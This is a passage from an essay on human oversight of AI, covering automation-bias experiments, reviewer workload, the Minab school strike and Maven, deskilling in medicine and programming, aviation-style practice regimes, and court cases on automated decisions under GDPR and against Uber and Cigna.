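More recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants in 1,526 simulated hiring rounds. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. Even some who thought the recommendations were poor could still be swayed by them. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand helped a little, making participants up to 13% more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job.

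The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a generic AI that favoured men and Germans.

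These participants followed the AI too little, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more in the experiment by always following it. Their aversion did not protect applicants from the generic AI, though. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, while those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the bias in favour of Germans.

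People did not reliably resist the advice that most needed correcting in either experiment, though they relied heavily on the AI in one and largely resisted it in the other. The Joint Research Centre's participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, even though the researchers had told them which one they were using. A reviewer improves accuracy only if she disagrees with the machine more often when it is wrong than when it is right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight should shift from individuals to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases.

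Human reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. A benefits caseworker with the same weakness would be more likely to notice a wrong digit in someone's income than to notice that the software had counted the wrong things as income.

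### Does expertise help?

Experts catch more AI errors than novices do, but sometimes they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

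Training in AI did not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, these doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those who saw error-free suggestions. The trial measured how doctors respond to bad advice, but not how often they would get it in practice.

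Many other experiments use people with no stake in the answer. Among the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are a clear exception, but this is still a good reason not to assume that a judge or a caseworker would behave like an online worker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability.

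### Where people and AI did better together

In some studies, people working with AI clearly did better than people working alone. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, randomly assigned general cardiologists to assess 107 patients with or without help from Google's medical AI, AMIE. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used AI found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. The cardiologists also corrected the AI. In one case, AMIE reported a heart abnormality that was not in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when a cardiologist questioned it.

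A court gives a default judgment against someone who hasn't responded to a claim, so there may be nobody else checking the creditor's papers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers with an AI assistant were 6% more accurate at checking the legal requirements, such as whether the debtor had agreed to the debt, and took over 25% less time.

Both results compare people who had AI with people who didn't. They are good evidence for giving reviewers AI tools, but they don't show that a reviewer improves on the AI working alone, which is what a decision-level rule assumes. Green mentions more relevant evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff were able to override many of the mistakes made by an algorithm that scored reports of neglect and abuse.

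The design of the review process can also help. Green points to promising results from asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Reviewers can then compare the suggestion with their own judgment, but they lose much of the time the algorithm would have saved.

Reviewing AI agents, which carry out long series of steps by themselves, raises further difficulties. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three user studies in which people missed small but important errors in an agent's record of its work. Presenting that record better made people more confident in their decisions but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

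### Twenty-four seconds a case

Suppose the benefits agency's software decides 12,000 cases a day, and ten reviewers work eight hours each to check them all. Without breaks, they have 24 seconds per case. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* spent about 55 seconds on each table and still got about a third of them wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that earlier research is inconclusive on whether time pressure makes people defer more to machines. But even an independent-minded reviewer can't read a tenancy agreement and three months of payslips in 24 seconds. To spend ten minutes on each case, the agency would need 250 reviewers.

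It could instead have its ten reviewers check a random sample. At ten minutes per case, they could check 480 cases a day, or 4% of the total. If 5% of all decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about 24 of the day's 600 errors, and the people affected by the other 576 must appeal or live with the result. Sampling would therefore protect few of the people the software assesses, but it would show that the error rate is roughly 5%, give or take two percentage points, and a minister could use that figure to decide whether to suspend the software.

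Reviewers with plenty of time can also make things worse by reversing correct decisions. The table assumes they review all 12,000 cases and catch 60% of the software's errors.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Correct decisions wrongly reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 2% | 468 |
| 5% | 600 | 4% | 696 |
| 1% | 120 | 1% | 167 |

As the software improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to reverse by mistake. With the more accurate software in the last row, review increases the total number of errors even though reviewers wrongly reverse only one correct decision in a hundred. But that total counts all errors equally. Wrongly losing food aid harms a family much more than one mistaken payment harms the treasury, so an agency could reasonably accept more errors overall if review prevented wrongful refusals.

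### Maven and the Minab school strike

Military use of AI is the hardest test of human review because targeting errors kill people and cannot be undone. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

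Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web (June 2026).

The 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes and does not show how long anyone spent on a decision. Planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war, and several teams can work at once. Twenty teams, for example, would have had about 29 minutes for each target. That could be enough for a careful check, but only if the reviewers' information was right.

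On the first day, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while some reports put the number at 175 or more. Many of the dead were children. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, said an unnamed US official cited by Michigan Public (2026).

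Accounts differ on why a U.S. strike hit an Iranian school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and it calls the early speculation about AI wrong. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* relays a CNN report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

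A later Bloomberg investigation attributed more of the failure to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, reports that Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026).

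These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because an out-of-date record could have misled both the software and the people using it. They also give no reason to doubt that a person approved the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper insisted that humans did, according to Particle.news, and retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

If the database was the main problem, a final approver who saw only its entry could have thought for an hour and still approved the strike. Someone needed to check the building itself, or find the note, well before the approval. If the military had reserved target verification for human analysts, someone would have been responsible for that check, although the military would probably have struck far fewer than 1,000 targets in a day. Even then, the analysts might have missed the error, since people were also responsible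 for keeping the database up to date.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted an initial report in April and US Central Command has held it since. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Until the Pentagon publishes them, outsiders cannot properly judge what the person who approved the strike knew, how long that person had, or how much the decision relied on Maven. Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The assurance that a human decided may well be true, but it does not show how good the review was.

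### What perfect review would miss

Even if every reviewer had enough time and caught every error, case review would still take the choice to use the software for granted, as Article 14 of the AI Act does. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that laws built around individual rights leave people little room to contest how AI concentrates power, and that regulation often arrives only after the important design choices have been made. Some courts will hear a challenge to a whole system, as in the South African grants case, but an ordinary appeal corrects only one decision.

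Reviewing individual decisions, however well, also doesn't show how much a government has automated overall. If a government makes 50 kinds of decision and automates two of them each year, software will do the first assessment for 40 of them after 20 years. Even if reviewers check every case flawlessly, no case file will show that total, and nobody will have chosen it, though people might be content with it.

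Third, reviewing individual decisions does not address dependence. Hours before the strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, writes that the tool was so embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months, and that the military used it in the attack. The president had clear formal authority to stop the government using Claude, but his order could not take effect in time. Human approval of each strike would not have changed that. An organisation can become dependent in this way even if its staff keep their skills.

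### What a reserved function would miss

Reserving a function does not by itself protect individuals either. Suppose a parliament keeps the final say over benefits. It sets the criteria, approves the software and votes every year on whether to continue, but nobody reviews individual cases. If the software gets 1% of its 12,000 daily decisions wrong, it will make 30,000 errors over 250 working days a year. Parliament might renew the software after correctly finding that caseworkers made more mistakes, but that would not help someone who had lost her rent money because of one of the software's errors.

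Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, would combine the two approaches. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that any human review it proposes works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This is close to Muller's "if", but adds a procedure. However, a legislature could approve an algorithm based on a vendor's impressive figures as carelessly as a tired caseworker approves a file, so public approval needs time and independent information too.

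*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) illustrates how case review and wider control can support each other, using an example from hiring. Interview software transcribes some applicants less accurately, which makes its evaluations of them unreliable. A recruiter can ignore an evaluation and judge the applicant herself, which protects one applicant at a time. Another overseer, who monitors the whole system, can switch off the evaluation module and warn the recruiters. The recruiter's reports help this overseer see that the problem goes beyond one interview.

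| | Decision-level rule | Reserved function |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The person affected by a particular decision | People's authority over a whole task, including whether machines do it |
| Whom it binds | Reviewers and the organisations that employ them | Those who could hand the task over, such as ministers, legislators and company boards |
| How it fails | Reviewers accept wrong outputs, reverse correct ones or run out of time | People keep formal authority but depend on the software, or individual errors go uncorrected |
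| What it needs | Time, reliable information, power to disagree, and evidence that review improves decisions | A defined list of functions, someone to enforce it, and the ability to take the work back |

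## Can people stay competent to use reserved authority?

People can probably stay competent enough to take many functions back from AI, but only if they keep practising, and nobody knows how much practice they need. In one study, experienced doctors working without AI found fewer growths in the bowel after they had got used to having it, though a later trial found no lasting decline. Programmers who let AI write their code understand less of it. Airlines have to test their pilots regularly, and a grid operator could test its staff in a similar way. Practice helps less where AI is far better than people, because someone who can still run a power grid by hand may be unable to tell whether the AI is running it badly.

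### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. It describes industrial plants and cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. With the routine work automated, operators still had to handle the rare, difficult cases but lost the daily practice that had prepared them.

An operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so he needs to be more skilled than average. But physical skills deteriorate without use. An operator who could once bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments overshoots when he is out of practice, and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own corrections. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their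 shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Monitoring an automated system is a poor substitute for operating it. Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

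As automation improves, people get less practice at taking over from it. If five crews share a control room and people must take over from the software six times a year, each crew handles about one real case a year. If better software reduces takeovers to one every two years, each crew handles one case a decade. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

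### Losing a skill and never learning it

An experienced caseworker may lose a skill by not using it, while a recruit who has always worked with software may never learn it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly separates skills people already hold from skills they are still forming. An agency can also lose knowledge that no single employee has, such as how its offices pass cases to one another when the system is down.

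These losses need different remedies. A refresher course may restore the caseworker's skill, but the recruit never learned that skill in the first place. Training individuals also won't show whether the whole agency could run without AI. Bainbridge was already worried about recruits in 1983, because the people supervising automated plants were former manual operators, and later generations could not be expected to have their skills.

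### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The main evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced software that highlights possible polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

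However, the clinics also became busier because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. They took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but could not rule out other differences between the two groups. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

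Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below their unaided rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the unaided doctors in those trials had already become worse at finding adenomas. The lower rate could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The clinics switched the software on and off by date, so nearly half of the later examinations were unaided and the doctors still got plenty of practice. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what a polyp looks like. They may instead have paid less attention. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, scheduling more unaided work may not be enough to maintain their performance.

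A Norwegian trial of AI in colonoscopy found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. After it was withdrawn, their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate.

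Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing measurable from the software, and doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The results for this group also do not rule out a fall of about five percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, though doctors' growing experience may have hidden a loss.

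The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Three of that study's authors, replying to letters about it, called their work "hypothesis-generating". In one of those letters, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors would need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

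### Learning to program with AI

The evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group scored 17% lower on a later quiz taken without AI, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need when they check a machine's code. The unaided programmers had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them to debug.

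Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 students to build a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an AI agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent produced a more accurate game but understood their own code much less well. When they later had to extend the game without the agent, they did only slightly better than the others, despite starting from better code. Novices with the agent also submitted code as accurate as the experts' code, so an employer could not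 have told from the finished work alone which of them would cope without the agent.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with 55 students in which 41% of those who had used AI could not later recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of the others. The AI users also spent about a third less time on the work, which may explain part of the difference.

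Experiments in mathematics had similar results. In one, described in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and those who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily once they had to work without it. In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, an AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%.

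AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted better among students who used AI for explanations than among the few who had it do the writing. Contractor and Reyes also cite work by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers drafted better on their own after using an AI assistant, but junior lawyers did not.

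Together, these experiments suggest that AI prevents learning mainly when it replaces the effort people learn from. But most of them lasted hours or weeks, so they do not show what happens over a career.

### What an organisation forgets

Much less research covers the loss of institutional knowledge. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts describe juniors asking AI the implementation questions they would once have asked colleagues. They still ask senior staff about business rules, the project's conventions and its overall design. This is fairly reassuring, since only people in the organisation know these things. But seniors who hear fewer basic questions may have fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

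Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported talking problems through with peers less often when they programmed with AI. They reported practically no change in how often they fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently.

Jordan (2026), in *Human Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, compares the risk to the offshoring of American manufacturing. Companies that moved production abroad expected to keep the design work at home, but their engineers lost contact with the factory floor and with knowledge that nobody had written down. The United States later committed $52.7 billion to rebuilding its chip industry. The comparison is loose, because those companies also gave up factories and suppliers, but it shows that rebuilding a capability can cost much more than keeping it.

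An organisation can check for this kind of loss only by trying to run the function without AI. The Pentagon would have needed months to remove Claude from its systems, and might have discovered this earlier in a drill. A drill would also show whether an agency could manage with its own staff, an ability the US rule on critical functions does not fully require.

### How aviation makes practice compulsory

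Jordan cites the crash of Air France Flight 447 as a warning, blaming it on manual skill lost through over-reliance on automation. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators emphasized instead that the crew had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. On that account, the pilots had never learned the skill they needed, and more manual flying near airports might not have saved them.

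Research on pilots suggests that manual and mental skills may fade at different rates. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft mostly well, even if they rarely practised doing so. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Most of the powers that people want to reserve for humans depend on this kind of thinking.

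Aviation regulators require airline pilots to keep practising. Under the standard US rules, a pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the aircraft type or an approved simulator. Captains must pass a proficiency check every year and, midway between these checks, take either another check or a simulator course. A pilot who fails cannot fly for the airline until she passes. Since 2019 airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and to fly by hand when airspeed readings are unreliable, as they were on Flight 447. Many airlines instead follow an approved alternative programme with its own schedule.

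Airlines have a reason to take practice seriously, because they lose a working pilot when one fails a regular test. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained, but does not require them to pass a regular test without the AI.

### Which remedies work?

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose that trainee endoscopists have regular sessions with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend such sessions for qualified staff too, and want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has tested them in a trial. The Polish result is a reason for caution, because those doctors already worked without AI about half the time.

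Simulators let people practise emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to arrange in real life. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should include general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

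AI may improve simulator training. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 968-person trial in which participants practised empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. Most offices use AI in roughly the opposite way to this trial, where people did the work and AI coached them.

An organisation can also keep staff in reserve, but people who only wait for an emergency lose their skills, so they need regular shifts and the same tests as everyone else. According to Jordan, the US Navy brought back training in celestial navigation in 2015 so that sailors could navigate if satellites failed. This keeps the skill in the ordinary workforce rather than among a few specialists.

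Drills with the AI switched off test whether people, data and procedures work together. They carry some risk, and organisations should not disguise them as real failures. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if someone artificially increased its failure rate.

### A grid control room

Suppose a national grid operator uses AI to balance supply and demand and route power through the network. The law reserves three decisions for people: cutting customers off, restarting the network after a blackout, and suspending the AI. Devices that isolate a fault within a fraction of a second stay automatic. Bainbridge accepted that people can't deal with failures this fast. She thought a process should not exist if its failure would have unacceptable consequences and no reliable automatic response was possible.

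A practice regime for this control room might look like this:

| Who practises | How often | What the test covers | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | Six months, mostly without AI, before they qualify | Running the network in normal conditions and explaining each action | Breaching a safety limit, or being unable to explain an action |
| Qualified and reserve operators | An hour a week with the AI's advice hidden, and a simulator check every six months | Diagnosing a fault, stabilising the network and choosing whom to cut off | Breaching a safety limit, or missing a planted error in the AI's advice |
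| Each crew and its supervisor | Twice a year in the simulator | Taking over without warning, with a fault they have not seen before | The simulated network collapses, or nobody takes charge |
| The whole organisation | One eight-hour period a year with the AI off | Staffing, data, contacts with power stations, and a shift handover | Staff have to turn the AI back on or call its supplier for help |

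Nobody has tested these intervals for grid operators, and the six-month check follows airline practice. The live drill should take place on a mild day with plenty of spare capacity. It would extend an existing practice, since North American reliability standards already require an annual test of backup control facilities lasting at least two continuous hours.

During the weekly hour, the AI would keep working in the background. An operator would record her own decision before seeing its advice, and a colleague could step in if she was about to make a serious mistake. The simulator should include subtle errors as well as complete failures, because subtle errors are harder to notice. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. For example, an AI system might route power around an overheating transformer for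 days, until no spare route was left.

An operator who fails a drill should stop using the reserved powers until she has retrained and passed. The organisation must also be able to fail, or managers could blame individuals for a lack of practice that the managers caused. One crew's results show little, because a crew that can take over only 80% of the time would still pass four drills in a row 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If five such crews each do two drills a year, the chance that they pass all ten is only 11%.

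RAND recommends testing reversibility capacity, which is whether people can take work back from an AI. Such a test could have a pass mark, with an organisation failing if its crews fail two or more of ten tests in a year. In a given year, this rule would have a 62% chance of detecting crews that succeed only 80% of the time, and about a 9% chance of wrongly penalising crews that succeed 95% of the time. An organisation that failed would have to train more staff, or give the AI less to do until people could take the work back.

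### When AI is far better than people

The hardest objection is that this practice prepares people to replace the AI but not to judge it. Like Green, Bainbridge doubted that people could check a machine that outperforms them, and she was writing about the computers of 1983. She called such checking "an impossible task" and thought people could at most judge whether the computer's decisions seemed acceptable overall.

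Suppose the AI predicts that the grid will collapse in four minutes unless operators cut power to 200,000 homes. A well-trained operator can refuse and take control herself. But she can't check the prediction in four minutes, and if the AI's predictions have been right for years, she has little reason to trust her own judgement over it. She could ask a separate AI system to check the prediction, but she would then need a reason to trust that system too.

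Taking over may also cause harm even if the operator does it perfectly. The AI might safely run power lines at 95% of capacity because it predicts flows precisely, while people need to stay at 80%. If the lines can carry 10 gigawatts and customers need 9, operators who take over must immediately cut off 1 gigawatt of demand. The better the AI gets, the more the network will come to depend on it, unless someone pays for spare capacity that the AI doesn't need.

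The ability to stop an AI system is still worth keeping. People don't have to be better than the system to see that it has sent contradictory commands, that hackers have taken it over, or that half the country has no electricity. In these cases, a clumsy human fallback is much better than none. But practice can't protect against an AI system that makes plausible but harmful choices that only an equally skilled expert would recognise.

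Bainbridge suggested a partial solution: have the computer make decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. A grid operator could do this for decisions to cut off power to homes, where the stakes are highest, and let the AI balance supply and demand by its own methods.

### Does setting goals need the same skills?

Another reply to the objection is that commanding a system requires different skills from checking its work. A patient can decide whether she wants an operation without knowing how to perform it. Jordan draws a similar line between factual work, at which AI excels, and judgements about values, which he thinks should stay with people. For the grid, somebody must decide how much customers should pay for fewer blackouts and who should lose power first, and skill in running the network doesn't settle either question.

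For example, suppose the AI's goal is to minimise the total minutes that customers spend without power. In a shortage, it can cut off a village of 500 customers for ten hours, a total of 300,000 customer-minutes, or a city district of 20,000 customers for 20 minutes, a total of 400,000. It will cut off the village every time. An official with no control-room training can see from the outage records that this is unfair. She can correct it by limiting how long any household may go without power, and she doesn't need to find an error in the AI's calculations to do so.

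However, people need facts to choose goals well. Jordan concedes that factual outputs can shape value judgements when AI produces enough of them. If the AI estimates that the official's limit would cost €400 million a year, she may drop the idea, even if the true cost is €40 million. She needs advisers who can tell when an estimate looks wrong, probably engineers who have run a network themselves. Setting goals therefore requires fewer skilled operators than taking over the grid, but it still requires some.

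Officials who set goals can also get out of practice if AI always gives them a finished list of options. They could use the operators' method and write down their own priorities, the alternatives they want considered and a rough estimate of the costs before reading the AI's analysis.

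## Can a reserved function be enforced?

Governments can enforce a reserved function fairly well when each decision has a date, a named decision-maker and an affected person who can complain, but hardly at all when software shapes the options before anyone decides. The central difficulty is that an inspector can check whether an official signed a decision, but not whether she made it herself. An official who writes down her own priorities before reading the AI's analysis leaves much the same paperwork as one who reads the analysis first and copies its priorities.

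### When a credit score counts as the decision

European courts have faced this problem under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law. Like Germany's section 35a, it might seem easy to avoid by having a person click "approve".

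The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, stresses the evidence that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

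As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, this was a factual finding about how lenders behave. The court also wanted to avoid a gap in which applicants had no right to learn how their score was calculated. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, it read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. That helps people who don't know that software decided their case. In a 2025 ruling on the Austrian arm of Dun & Bradstreet, the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

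The SCHUFA test lets a court look beyond who signed a decision, but it measures how often decisions match the score, not how much the score influenced them. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may have followed the scores, or they may have read the files and found the same unpaid debts that lowered the scores.

### Uber's symbolic reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without personal contact. Uber said its staff had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a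 barrister who assisted the drivers. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated.

Drivers could not have known what happened inside Uber's offices, so a court that took the company's word would have had no evidence to examine. A law on reserved functions could go further by presuming that software made the decision unless the organisation shows what its people contributed.

Three of the four drivers in the deactivation case won access to information about the decisions, but did not win their jobs back, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber still had not complied by October 2023. A court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023). At that rate, another year of noncompliance would cost €1.46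 million, which a company of Uber's size could easily afford.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The US health insurer Cigna is the best-known example of apparent compliance on paper. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* cites a ProPublica report that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that one medical director allegedly rejected 60,000 claims in a month. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken her 10,000 hours, and the longest months have only 744.

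Cigna's software, PxDx, compares the procedure a doctor billed for with the patient's diagnosis. Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. A quick denial can be correct, for instance if a plan plainly excludes a test for that diagnosis, but in that case the rule determines the outcome and the reviewing doctor's signature adds nothing to the decision.

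The courts have not yet decided whether spending 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim counts as reviewing it. In spring 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action against Cigna proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reports that he also dismissed three plaintiffs because Cigna said the algorithm had not evaluated their insurance claims. Patients can rarely find out whether an algorithm evaluated their claims before they sue.

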